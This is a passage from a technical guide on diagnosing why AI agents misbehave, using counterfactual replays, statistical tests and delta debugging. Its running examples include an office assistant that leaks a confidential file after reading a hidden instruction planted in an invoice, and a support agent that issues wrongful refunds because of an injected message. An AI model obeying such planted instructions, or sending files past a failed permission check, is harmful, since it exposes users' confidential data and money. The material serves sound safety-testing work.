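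*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests whether a model can repair another agent's failed run by replacing a single action. Its criteria for including a failure were stricter. The agent had to fail at least two of three fresh attempts, then recover in at most one of five restarts with nothing changed. Of 78 repeatable failures, 62 passed the restart test.

They also test each repair against a control. They run five continuations with the replacement action and five with the agent's original action, restarting both in the same way, and take the difference in success rates. This keeps luck or the effect of restarting from being mistaken for an effect of the repair. Removing an injected change needs a similar control, a replay with all five changes still on, because one in five of those replays shows no misbehavior in the random version of the office assistant.

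### Where to restart

A replay can start from the beginning, from a saved checkpoint, or after re-executing a prefix (the recorded actions up to some step).

| Restart point | What stays fixed | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| The beginning | The task, the model and the other changes | How much does this change alter the agent's behavior on the task? |
| A re-executed prefix | Also the agent's recorded actions up to the chosen step | Given how the run began, does this change alter what the agent does next? |
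| A saved checkpoint | Also the saved state of the environment at that step | The same question as for a prefix, without repeating the earlier actions |

Starting from the beginning is the natural choice for injected changes, since the tester sets the switches before the run anyway. But the agent takes a new path each time. Pakhomov and Nijkamp report a similar objection from Who&When Pro, a benchmark of failed runs with planted errors: if a tool regenerates the whole run, the part before the planted error can change too. Who&When Pro gives no figure for how often this happens.

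Re-executing the prefix prevents the drift. Canale and Soulis repeat every recorded action in a simulated online shop and check that each response matches the original byte for byte before they intervene. This works because their tools are deterministic. It would not work with a live mailbox, because repeating the prefix would send the same emails twice. Restoring a checkpoint avoids the repetition, but it recovers only the state that someone chose to save.

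The choice of restart point can change the size of the effect. Suppose the office assistant opens the invoice containing A in only 56% of runs, the rate at which Lia and Dipta's planted text reached their agents. With the rates from the random version, an agent run from the beginning leaks 47% of the time with A on (0.56 × 80% + 0.44 × 5%) and 5% with A off, a difference of 42 percentage points. If the tester instead restarts at the moment the agent asks for the invoice, the rates are 80% and 5%, a difference of 75 points. Both differences are correct, but the 42 points measure the effect of planting the instruction and the 75 points measure the effect of reading it.

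Restarting the run after the agent has seen the change tests very little. If the tester restarts the office assistant two steps before it sends the file and deletes the instruction from the stored invoice, the instruction is still in the agent's conversation history. The agent leaks the file again, and A appears not to be the cause. The same caution applies to the Mythos 5 experiments, where Järviniemi and colleagues added their clarifications partway through the run. Those experiments don't show what the model would have done with the same information from the beginning.

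Editing the history also leaves in place any changes the agent has already made to the world. Suppose the assistant copied the confidential file into a public folder after the permission check timed out. If the tester restarts a few steps later and edits the history so that the check appears to have refused, the copy is still in the public folder. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that this kind of edit measures only the direct effect of what the agent was shown, given the current state of the world. The total effect of the timeout includes the copying, so measuring it requires restarting before the timeout or editing both the history and the folder. The edited history may also conflict with the folder's contents in a way that no real run would produce.

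The state of the world can greatly affect how well an agent performs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a benchmark in which coding agents fix several bugs in the same project. The agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each fix from a correct copy of the code, but 36.5% when they started from the code their earlier fixes had left.

### When the agent leaves the recorded path

If the removed change mattered, the agent will act differently from then on, and the recorded tool responses will no longer match its actions. For example, it may search for a document it never looked for in the original run, and the record has no result for that search.

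The simplest remedy is to use a stored response where one fits and call the real tool otherwise, as AgentCheck does. It stores each response under the tool's name, the arguments and the call's position, so a reworded search query won't match a stored one even if it means the same thing. Calling real tools is also a problem because the clean run may have changed the data they use. For example, if the assistant moved the invoice to a "processed" folder during the clean run, a replay that departs from the recorded path and looks in the inbox folder will find nothing there unless the tester has reset the files. The AgentCheck paper recommends live comparisons only with read-only or isolated tools.

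A simulated environment is better if the tester has the resources to build one. Every tool in Canale and Soulis's shop computes its response from the current state of the simulated world, so an unexpected call still gets a consistent answer. The alternative that takes the least work is to have a language model predict how the rest of the run would have gone, but then the tester doesn't observe the outcome.

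Stored responses are particularly hard to use with the office assistant. If the tester records a clean run to supply responses whenever a change is off, the recording won't include the permission tool's answer about sending the confidential file outside the company, because without the hidden instruction the assistant has no reason to ask. To switch B off while A is on, the tester needs a working permission tool.

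### AgentCheck: altering exactly one response

AgentCheck automates the comparison between a clean run and a faulty one:

1. The agent performs the task with its real tools, and the program stores every response.
2. The agent performs the task again and receives the stored responses, except at one chosen call (for example, the first call to the permission tool), where the program alters the response. Calls that match nothing in the store go to the real tools.
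3. The program applies pass/fail checks specific to the fault and finds the first step at which the two runs differ.
4. If the developer has a candidate fix, the agent runs a third time with the fix in place and the same fault at the same call. The program confirms the fix if every check that failed before now passes.

In one example, a tool that validates a schedule times out, but the agent still tells the user that the schedule is valid. With a fix that retries failed calls, the first call times out again, the second succeeds, and the agent answers correctly.

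The program comes with 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 types of fault. Of the five agent configurations, the one using DeepSeek passed the most scenarios, 105, followed by two using Gemini with 96 each, one using GPT-4.1 mini with 89, and one using Llama with 77. In one scenario, the agent has to give the current population of India, but the program replaces the up-to-date figure with one from the 2011 census. Three configurations reported the old number as current, although the response included the year.

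Retrying raised Llama's score on timeouts from 3 out of 10 to 10 out of 10, while no fix helped with outdated data. The improvement on timeouts is partly due to the test's design, because the program alters only one call and the retry gets the real response. Retrying would not help if the tool stayed down. The final verdict covers only the checks that failed earlier, so a fix that made the agent fail a different check would still count as confirmed.

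The scores may not be fully repeatable. Running 36 of the scenarios again with the same stored responses gave identical pass/fail results. But Llama passed 8 of the 10 scenarios with tool errors in the main comparison and only 5 of 10 in the baseline for the experiment on fixes, even though nothing should have differed between the two.

Fixed rules decide the pass/fail verdicts. A language model adds labels for whether the agent noticed the fault, how it recovered and whether it expressed uncertainty. Two people labeled 224 of the same instances, and the model agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.69 to 0.87 between the model and each person and 0.66 to 0.85 between the two people. This agreement supports the model's labels but doesn't test the pass/fail rules.

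AgentCheck's main limitation for this problem is that it injects one fault at a time, so it would miss the office assistant's leak. The design would be fairly easy to extend. The program would keep a list of alterations, each with its own switch, and the tester would start with all of them on and turn them off one by one.

### Causal Agent Replay: drawing a step again

*Causal Agent Replay* starts from a failed run and asks which step was responsible. It treats the run as a sequence of states, actions and tool responses that ends in an outcome score, and defines five operations on a step:

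- **do_resample** lets the same model choose the action again, with nothing else altered.
- **do_action** forces a particular action.
- **do_observation** replaces the tool's response.
- **do_context** edits the history that the agent sees.
- **do_policy** switches to a different model from that step on.

After any of these, the agent makes all its later decisions afresh. The program repeats this many times and computes a confidence interval for the change in the rate of bad outcomes.

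The basic test applies do_resample to each step in turn, keeping the recorded actions before it. Resampling a step won't change the outcome if it was already settled by then.

Redrawing an early step also redraws every step after it, which is why a step with no influence could look as important as the decisive one in Mahale's four-step chain. For example, a support agent reads a customer's message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund. It looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. If the agent would decide to refund half the time from the same starting point, redrawing the decision lowers the rate of wrongful refunds from 100% in the recorded run to 50%. Redrawing the harmless lookup also lowers it to 50%, because the agent then has to make the decision again. Redrawing either of the last two steps leaves it at 100%.

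*Causal Agent Replay* separates the lookup from the decision with a point-of-commitment rule, which selects the latest step whose confidence interval excludes zero. Here the rule selects the decision, the last step at which choosing again could have avoided the refund.

This is a reasonable rule, but the step it selects can depend on the number of replays. If the agent backs out 2% of the time when it is about to issue the refund, twenty replays will probably miss this, and the rule will select the decision. With a few thousand replays, the interval for the issuing step would exclude zero, and the rule would select that step instead. So far, the evidence that the method works comes from artificial models with a known answer. In a three-step model whose middle step determined the outcome, the method correctly identified that step. The paper also proposes Shapley values for failures that need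 two bad steps together.

More basically, do_resample can't answer our question because it finds points where the agent might have chosen differently in the *same* environment. In the fixed version of the office assistant, the agent never chooses differently, so every new draw of every step ends in a leak. No interval excludes zero, and the test finds nothing, even though the leak plainly depends on the hidden instruction.

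### Four tools that correct the agent

Several other tools repair a step instead of sampling it again. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) corrects each action in turn until the task succeeds. *REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a diagnosis, tests it with a repair and revises it based on the result. Ma and colleagues' method and *CausalFlow* also test repairs.

| Tool | What it replaces or adds | What happens to the rest of the run |
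|---|---|---|
| AgenTracer, by Zhang and colleagues | An action, corrected by a model that has the right solution | Simulated again from that step |
| CausalFlow | A step, with three corrections proposed by a model | Executed if the task allows it, otherwise predicted by a model |
| DoVer, by Ma and colleagues | A plan or message from the agent that directs the team | Executed three times from a checkpoint |
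| REFLECT, by Lin and colleagues | A repair message, added to the recorded conversation | Executed |

The last column matters most for CausalFlow. CausalFlow reports repairing 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%), but only the 201 repairs on programming tasks were tested by real execution. For the other 354, a model predicted that the corrected run would succeed. The researchers checked a sample of 30 repairs by hand from each of the two web-browsing benchmarks and found that 90.9% and 86.2% were correct. That is fairly good, but roughly one predicted repair in ten was wrong.

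A correction can also contain information that the agent never had. AgenTracer's correcting model is given the right solution and told not to reveal all of it, and CausalFlow's is given the right answer. Without the answer, CausalFlow did 21 percentage points worse on one benchmark of difficult questions. A rescued run therefore shows that help at that step would have been enough, but not that the agent made its mistake there. Canale and Soulis limit the information a correction can carry by allowing only one replacement action and removing or shortening its free text, so the correcting model can't pass on a plan. They still warn that an effective repair may not be at the earliest cause.

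A search that stops at the first success can also be misled by luck. AgenTracer goes through the run from the start and labels the step with the earliest correction that works as decisive. Suppose a tool did this with the random office assistant, trying each correction once, and the first five steps were irrelevant. One in five replays comes out clean anyway, so there is a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) that the tool would label one of those five steps as decisive. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, REFLECT also tries a placebo message and the real repair at the wrong step, which are useful controls against this kind of error.

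AgenTracer can also obtain labels without the search. It corrupts one action in a successful run, and if the run then fails, it labels that action as the cause. This is closer to perturbation testing, except that AgenTracer changes the agent's action rather than its environment.

DoVer deals most carefully with edits that the agents don't carry out. It counts a diagnosis as validated if at least two of three edited runs succeed. It counts one as refuted only if the agents carried out the edit in at least two runs and still made little progress. Otherwise the result is usually inconclusive, which happened in 29% to 67% of attempts, depending on the dataset. In one case, the edit told a web-browsing agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent had no tool for doing so, and the failed run therefore didn't test the diagnosis. Ma and colleagues also found that several different edits could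 each repair the same run, so there may be no single step to find.

### Replacing what the agent read

Apart from AgentCheck, these tools are mainly designed to find the step that led to the misbehavior. For the support agent, *Causal Agent Replay* identifies the decision to refund and shows the context for that decision, including the hidden instruction. The test varied only the agent's choice and left the instruction in every run, so it can't show whether the instruction caused the refund, even though readers will naturally blame it.

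The do_observation operation can test the effect of a change in the environment. The tester removes the instruction from the message that contains it, lets the agent continue from there many times, and compares the rate of wrongful refunds with the rate when the instruction stays. The other tools could be adapted to do this by replacing the response the agent gets from a tool instead of the agent's action.

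Removing an injected change is easier than correcting an action because the tester made the change and has the original version. Nobody has to guess what the agent should have done or show a model the right answer. Removing the change may still alter other things, such as the length of the text, which need their own controls.

The replacement has to cover every route by which the change reaches the agent. The agent may read the invoice again later, so the tester should replace the stored file as well as the one response. If the run restarts after the agent has summarized the invoice in its notes, the tester must also edit the notes, using do_context. Restarting before the agent first opens the invoice avoids most of this work.

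### Removing A, B and C

Suppose the office assistant opens the invoice at step 3, reads the note about the logs at step 6, calls the permission tool at step 9, opens the old policy at step 11 and sends the file at step 14. The tester has confirmed that all five changes arrived and that the leak recurs when they are all on.

**Removing A.** The tester restarts at step 3 and gives the agent the invoice without the hidden instruction. The agent processes it and sends nothing outside the company, so the leak depended on the instruction when the other four changes were present. This replay doesn't test whether the instruction would be enough without them. In the random version, one clean replay is weak evidence that removing A helped. It has a 95% chance of occurring if removing A lowers the leak rate to 5%, and a 20% chance if removing A does nothing, so it favors the first explanation by less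 than five to one.

**Removing B.** The tester restarts at step 9 with a working permission tool, which refuses the request. The agent then reads the old policy, which allows outside sharing, and sends the file. Repairing the permission tool alone would not have prevented this leak, and the company needs to know that before it announces a fix. This does not show that the timeout is harmless. A single replay is more informative here than it was for A. In the random version, the chance of a leak is 80% if the removal does nothing and 5% if it works, so seeing a leak favors "does nothing" by 16 to 1.

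To remove C, the tester restarts at step 11 with the current policy, which forbids outside sharing. The permission tool never refused, and the agent still sends the file, so updating the policy alone would not have been enough to stop it either.

In the trajectory with B off, the agent quoted the policy just before sending the file, so the policy may have caused the leak in place of the broken check. The quotation alone doesn't prove this, so the tester restarts at step 9 with both B and C off, and the file stays inside the company. With A, D and E present, the leak therefore needs B or C, and the two earlier replays show that either is enough.

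Removing D and E one at a time can't rule them out, even if the file leaks both times. Every result so far would fit the true rule, A ∧ (B ∨ C), but would fit A ∧ (B ∨ C) ∧ (D ∨ E) equally well. Under the second rule, the agent also needs at least one of the note about the logs and the long email thread, just as it needs at least one of B and C. To tell the two rules apart, the tester has to replay the run with both D and E removed.

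## Checking that a replay can be trusted, and how many runs it takes

The replays with A, B and C removed were easy to interpret because the fixed version of the office assistant leaks every time its conditions hold. Real agents can behave differently on identical input, and a restored state can differ from the original in ways nobody recorded. If an agent doesn't misbehave in a replay, the tester has to rule out luck and a faulty replay before concluding that the removed change caused the misbehavior.

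### Why the same input can give a different run

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so identical requests should produce identical text. Hosted models often return different text anyway, and some frontier models no longer accept a temperature setting, as *Causal Agent Replay* points out.

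*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the problem to rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the order in which it adds numbers depends on the batch size. Other people's traffic therefore slightly changes the probabilities computed for your request. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one ranks higher.

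To measure the effect, the researchers asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When they switched to arithmetic routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, these routines took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. Testers who run an open-weight model themselves can accept the slowdown, but users of a hosted model usually can't choose these routines. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the graphics processors also change a model's answers.

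Fixing the random seed, the number that starts a random generator, does not guarantee that a replay will match the original run. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) notes that vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, does not reproduce seeded output exactly when it batches requests. In *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026), the researchers replayed one interrupted run with matching seeds, and the replay differed from the part they had already recorded. They sensibly kept the replay as a separate run instead of attaching its ending to the old beginning.

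The environment also adds randomness. Tools fail intermittently, login tokens expire, and search results change. The harness can add randomness too. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, found this in a benchmark called Agent Security Bench. Its code passes the agent's list of tools through a Python data structure whose order depends on a hidden seed, and Python draws a new seed each time the program starts. In one test case, the agent played a psychological counselor with two harmless tools and one planted by an attacker. The attack failed under a seed that put the attacker's tool last in the list and succeeded under one that put it first.

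The model may also change between runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, fixed the versions of their coding agents and the names of their hosted models, but the hosting companies' builds, load or routing could still change without any record. A tester who runs all the replays with A on Monday and all those without A on Tuesday can't distinguish the effect of A from that of an update on Monday night. Alternating between the two conditions largely avoids this. Testers who host their own model should also run both conditions on one server, since Bounite and Iklassov found that results from two servers with identical settings could differ on as many as 116 of 397 test cases.

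### How much agents vary in practice

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 office-style tasks, ten times each, at temperature 1. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same call, so all the variation came from the models. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between runs was 0.87 for the sequence of tools and 0.69 for the arguments passed to them. The agents' closing messages matched word for word in fewer than 5% of comparisons. Of the pairs of runs that diverged, 60% did so within the first two steps. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are now old, so the exact figures may not apply to current agents.

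Yagubyan found that differences in tool-call arguments did not predict failure and called them benign. That is reasonable for ordinary tasks, where it rarely matters how an agent phrases a search, but not for the office assistant. Whether it sends a file to a colleague or to an outsider, it uses the same tool at the same point in the sequence, so only the argument differs.

Coding agents diverge just as early. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) draws on 60,000 runs on a benchmark of 500 software repairs. Depending on the agent, the benchmark score moved by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between identical repetitions. Temperature 0 delayed the first difference between two runs but did not make the scores steadier. In one case at temperature 0, two runs shared their first 93 tokens of reasoning, then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check".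 In the first run, the agent looked in a single file and put its repair in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

Safety results also vary between repeated runs. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested 12 models three times on each of 73 aircraft emergency tasks in a simulated cockpit, and 30.6% of the model-task pairs had both successes and failures. When Bounite and Iklassov repeated identical security tests through commercial interfaces, 13.8% of the verdicts changed for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.1% for Gemini 4 Argon.

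These averages are a poor guide to any particular failure. In *AgentLens* (2026), a coding agent run five times passed 15 of 32 test points every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. A tester investigating a leak needs to know how often *that* leak recurs, so the procedure starts by repeating the failed run with everything on.

Checking the grading more carefully does not remove this variation. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a safety test of four versions of a model, run twice at temperature 0. The two runs ranked the versions differently. Grading one run's saved answers five times measured the grader's consistency, but only generating new answers could reveal that the ranking was unstable.

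### Executed counterfactuals and the replay certificate

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who attributes an agent's behavior to something in its history should test the claim by replaying the run from an intermediate step with only that part of the history changed. This is an executed counterfactual, rather than one imagined from the transcript. They also accept an indirect method of attribution if its developers have validated it against executed tests.

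In their notation, the environment state *sₜ* at step *t* contains the files, databases and messages. The process state *pₜ* contains what the running software holds in memory, including its random generators and open connections. Together they form the executable state *xₜ* = (*sₜ*, *pₜ*). The history *hₜ* is what the agent can see. The experiment replaces *hₜ* with an edited history while keeping *xₜ* the same.

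They distinguish four types of edit:

- repairing errors in the history;
- attributing the same words to a different source, such as a tool instead of the agent itself;
- substituting harmless material of the same length;
- inserting an error where there was none.

For example, a tester could test the hidden instruction in the office assistant's invoice by replacing it with an equally long paragraph about delivery times.

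All of this assumes that the restored state is *xₜ*. To check this, Pakhomov and Nijkamp ask for a replay certificate, which is a measured rate of agreement between the restored state and a reference. The tester sets the required level of agreement in advance, restores the state without editing anything, continues with a fixed rule for choosing actions, and compares the result with a continuation that did not use the snapshot. None of the attribution tools that Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined, including DoVer, REFLECT and *Causal Agent Replay*, reports such a measurement. Canale and Soulis's byte-for-byte check, which Pakhomov and Nijkamp do not discuss, comes close, but it covers only the actions before the restart.

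The demand for an executed test seems right to me only in the weaker of two possible readings.

Under that reading, a causal claim needs a test by intervention and some measurement showing that the restoration works. How closely Pakhomov and Nijkamp require a replay to agree with the original depends on the claim. A stricter reading, requiring every replay to match the original exactly, would rule out almost all work on hosted models.

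### Identical snapshots that behaved differently

Pakhomov and Nijkamp's main experiment shows why it isn't enough to check that two saved states look the same. It uses AgentCE-Bench, a simulated environment where tools can fail at random. A fixed rule with access to the correct answers determined every action, so no language model was involved. They saved snapshots at 24 states and computed a hash of each, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the saved data change.

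With random failures switched off, every restored snapshot passed the hash check, which also caught all 45 small, deliberate changes to the saved data. When each tool call had a 5% or 20% chance of failing, five restored copies of the same snapshot disagreed with one another in 17 of the 24 states at the lower rate and 22 at the higher one, although their hashes were identical.

The cause was the random number generator. A generator started from a given seed always produces the same sequence of numbers, and each tool call uses the next number to decide whether the tool fails. The snapshot did not record how far along the sequence the run had got, so a tool call that succeeded in the original run could fail in the replay.

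Setting the seed made the problem harder to see. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored the copies into processes with the same seed as the live run, the copies agreed with one another in all 24 states. But each copy started from the beginning of the random number sequence, while the live run had already used some of those numbers.

| Comparison, with one seed per state | States that differed, 5% tool failures | States that differed, 20% tool failures |
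|---|---|---|
| Five restored copies, with one another | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Restored copy, with the live run | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Restored copy plus position in the random stream, with the live run | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| State rebuilt by repeating the recorded actions, with the live run | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

Comparing a copy with the live run, or with a state rebuilt from the recorded actions, exposes the fault in the replay. A tester who compared the copies only with each other would have missed it and approved the replay.

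The experiment does not show that this fault leads to wrong conclusions about agents. Pakhomov and Nijkamp acknowledge that they could not measure its effect on a model's behavior because the experiment used no model. The final grade stayed the same in all 24 states because the fixed rule retried failed calls until they worked, so a tester who cared only about that grade could have used the faulty snapshots safely. An agent that gives up after one timeout, or treats the timeout as permission to proceed, might be affected much more, but nobody has measured this.

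In a related check, *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (Liu and Lu, 2026) re-executed the recorded code from 71 archived failures in AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps, also without a model. With the declared seed, 42 of the 71 runs reproduced the printed output, the database changes and the test results. Resetting the random generator before every step raised this to 68. Most of the difference came from the printed expiry details of login tokens. When printed output was ignored, 66 runs matched with the declared seed and 70 with the resets.

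The looser comparison can miss differences that matter, because whether two states are close enough depends on what the agent does next. In one pair of reconstructions that passed all the original checks, Liu and Lu ran a further program that logged out and then tried to create a playlist with another login token. One reconstruction allowed this, but the other didn't because its two tokens were identical and logging out had cancelled both.

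### Exact replay and equal distributions

Exact replay means that two continuations with the same random numbers are identical bit for bit. Equality of distributions is a weaker requirement. Individual continuations with fresh random numbers may differ, but each outcome must be as likely in the replay as in the original run.

A claim about one run, such as "this leak would not have happened without A", needs exact replay. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) lists four requirements for this. The task, code and settings must stay fixed, and the software must behave deterministically given its inputs. The record must include every model response, tool result and scheduling decision that affects the state. The replay must also check that each recorded response matches the request it answers. Meeting these requirements can reproduce the run up to the change. After that, the agent needs new responses,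 which are again subject to the hidden random draws discussed earlier, so exact replay alone doesn't settle the claim.

To support a claim about rates, such as "A raises the leak rate from 5% to 80%", replays only have to produce the same distribution of outcomes as the original runs. The tester repeats the run many times in each condition and checks that restoring the state does not itself change the leak rate. For hosted models, this is usually the only option. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to one hosted model, and none of the four comparable calls reproduced the original answer, while all 34 calls to a server they controlled did.

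Showing that two distributions are equal takes many runs, because failing to find a difference in a small sample proves little. Suppose a tester wants to show that restored runs of the office assistant leak at the same rate as runs that never used the snapshot, to within 10 percentage points. If both rates are really 80%, the tester needs about 275 runs of each type for an 80% chance of showing this. Restarting from the beginning avoids having to restore an intermediate state, although the tester still has to reset the environment properly. This is a good reason to prefer full reruns for injected changes, unless the claim concerns a late step.

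The result of a perfectly repeatable comparison can still depend on which settings happened to be chosen. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, used a deterministic engine to study how agents respond to error messages. Every rerun gave the same tokens, so any difference between two conditions came from the way the error reached the model. They note that their experiment does not test models that sample their answers at random.

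Bounite and Iklassov found that, with a fixed Python seed, each of their seven open-weight agents gave identical results every time. Changing the seed altered up to 17% of an agent's verdicts, but the overall attack success rate moved by at most 5 points because changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out.

Fixing the order of the tools was no better. In the benchmark, the attackers' tool names started with capital letters and the harmless ones with lowercase letters, so alphabetical sorting put the attacker's tool first. For one Llama model, 118 of 400 attacks succeeded under reverse alphabetical sorting and 193 of 400 under alphabetical sorting. Repeating the test with either order alone would not show how much the order affected the result. Varying such details at random, and recording them, is safer than fixing them at one value.

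### Estimating a failure rate

In the random version of the office assistant, a single run of a failing condition comes out clean 20% of the time. Taking the majority of five runs reduces the chance of wrongly judging the condition clean to about 6%, since at most two of the five would have to leak. But a majority vote shows only whether the agent usually leaks. If removing a change lowers the leak rate from 80% to 60%, most groups of five will still have a majority of leaks, and the tester will usually miss a substantial effect.

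It is better to report the rate with an interval. The Wilson interval works well for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. If a fraction *p* of *n* runs fail, the 95% interval is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

| Leaks observed | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 38% to 96% |
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
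| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
| 0 of 5 | 0% | 0% to 43% |
| 0 of 20 | 0% | 0% to 16% |
| 0 of 100 | 0% | 0% to 4% |

Five clean replays are compatible with a leak rate of 43%, so they don't show that a repair works.

The run that prompted the investigation should not count toward the rate, because the tester selected it for its failure. This matters most when failures are rare. If the agent leaks in 2% of runs, 20 replays with nothing removed have a 67% chance of all being clean. A tester who removed D and then saw 20 clean replays could easily believe that D was the cause.

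Crashed runs can also be mistaken for safe ones. Bounite and Iklassov found that Agent Security Bench reported an attack success rate of 0% when the model server had rejected every request and the agent had done nothing. They score such runs as inconclusive and report their share separately. They still count a run as a failed attack if the agent worked normally but chose not to act.

### Telling two rates apart

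To judge whether removing a change helped, the tester needs an interval for the *difference* between two rates. Suppose the agent leaks in 16 of 20 runs with every change in place and in 12 of 20 with one change removed. The observed drop is 20 points, but a standard method that combines the two Wilson intervals gives a range from an increase of 8 points to a drop of 44, so the tester can't tell from these runs whether the change matters. If the agent leaked in only 1 of 20 runs after the removal, the range would be a drop of 46 to 88 points, and the tester could conclude that removing the change helped.

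Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka use a common rule for choosing the number of runs in advance. For each arm, meaning each of the two conditions, it is approximately

*n* = 16 × variance / (difference)².

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a test that has a 5% false-alarm rate. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), averaged over the two arms.

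To tell 80% from 60%, the average variance is (0.16 + 0.24)/2 = 0.20, and the squared difference is 0.04. The rule gives 16 × 0.20/0.04 = 80 runs per arm. To tell 2% from 1%, the average variance is 0.01475 and the squared difference is 0.0001, so the tester needs about 2,360 runs per arm.

| Leak rates to distinguish | Runs per arm |
|---|---|
| 80% and 5% | 8 |
| 80% and 60% | about 80 |
| 2% and 1% | about 2,360 |

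The first row comes from an exact calculation, since the approximation is unreliable for so few runs. That few should be enough for the office assistant, where removing A has a very large effect. The last row is a serious obstacle for safety work, because the worst failures of a deployed agent are likely to be rare. At a failure rate of 2%, a tester needs 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure. As a rule of thumb, if *n* runs produce no failures, the true rate is probably below 3/*n*, so 300 clean runs suggest a rate below 1%.

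Restarting just before the critical decision can raise the failure rate and reduce the number of runs needed, but it answers the narrower question described earlier. The tester should fix the number of runs beforehand, because adding runs until the result looks convincing produces far more false alarms than the stated 5%.

### Several changes and shared random seeds

Testing more changes makes a false alarm more likely. If none of five changes has any effect and the tester checks each independently at the 5% level, the chance of blaming at least one is again 23%.

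Holm's correction limits the chance of wrongly blaming any of the five changes to at most 5%. The tester first calculates a p-value for each change, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the change had no effect. They sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the smallest with 0.05/5 = 0.01, the next with 0.05/4 = 0.0125, and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. Suppose the p-values are 0.0001 for A, 0.03 for D (the note about the logs) and more than 0.2 for the rest. A passes, but the tester can't yet blame D because 0.03 is greater than 0.0125, although D would have passed at the 5% level if tested on its own.

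All five comparisons also use the same runs with everything on. If those runs happen to contain too few leaks, every removal will look less effective than it is. It therefore helps to give this arm more runs than each of the others, ideally about √5, or 2.2, times as many.

Sharing random seeds between arms can make a comparison more precise. If the same tools fail at the same moments with and without A, those failures can't create a difference between the arms. If the agent leaks in 80% of runs in one arm and 60% in the other, the best case is that every seed that produces a leak in the 60% arm also produces one in the 80% arm. The tester would then need roughly 30 to 40 pairs of runs instead of 80 runs per arm. The analysis has to keep the pairs together, for example with McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs whose outcomes differ.

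Sharing seeds usually saves fewer runs with a language model, because its random draws stop matching once the two texts diverge. It works best for parts of the environment that the tester controls, such as tool failures and the order of a list. For example, Bounite and Iklassov use secret keys to set the tool order in each test case, with the same keys in both arms. Their matched test compares the arms key by key. With five keys, the smallest possible p-value is 2/2⁵, or 0.0625, so the test needs at least six keys to reach the 5% level, however large the effect.

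For the random office assistant, eight runs with each of the five changes removed in turn, plus eight with all five present, would take 48 runs. Testing all 32 combinations eight times each would take 256 runs, and with ten changes, testing every combination eight times would take 8,192.

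## Finding the smallest set of changes that still produces the failure

A tester can skip most of those 32 or 1,024 combinations by using delta debugging, a software engineering technique that switches off changes in groups and leaves them off whenever the failure persists. It stops when switching off any one of the remaining changes would make the failure disappear. On the fixed version of the office assistant, it can take three runs to find two changes that are enough to cause the leak.

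### Which change broke the program

*Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?* (Zeller, 1999) describes a new release of the debugger GDB that no longer worked with Zeller's graphical front end. About 178,000 lines had changed since the previous release. Zeller's tool grouped them into 8,721 changes, applied selected groups to the old version, rebuilt the program and tested it. Each rebuild took about six minutes, so trying every change alone would have taken 37 days. After 470 tests and 48 hours, the tool found the responsible line, which changed "arguments" to "argument list" in a message that the front end needed to read.

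The injected changes in a safety test fit this scheme well. The clean run corresponds to the old release, and the run with every change turned on corresponds to the new one.

Zeller's first algorithm needed three assumptions to guarantee a minimal answer: adding changes to a failing set never makes it pass (monotony), every combination gives a clear result, and there is only one minimal set to find. The last assumption is false for the office assistant, because {A, B} and {A, C} both produce the leak, but A, the only change they share, does not produce it alone.

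### The ddmin algorithm

Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, introduced an algorithm called ddmin that doesn't need these assumptions for its main guarantee. It starts with a set of changes that produces the failure and works as follows:

1. Split the set into *n* parts of roughly equal size, beginning with *n* = 2.
2. Test each part alone. If one produces the failure, keep only that part and return to step 1 with *n* = 2.
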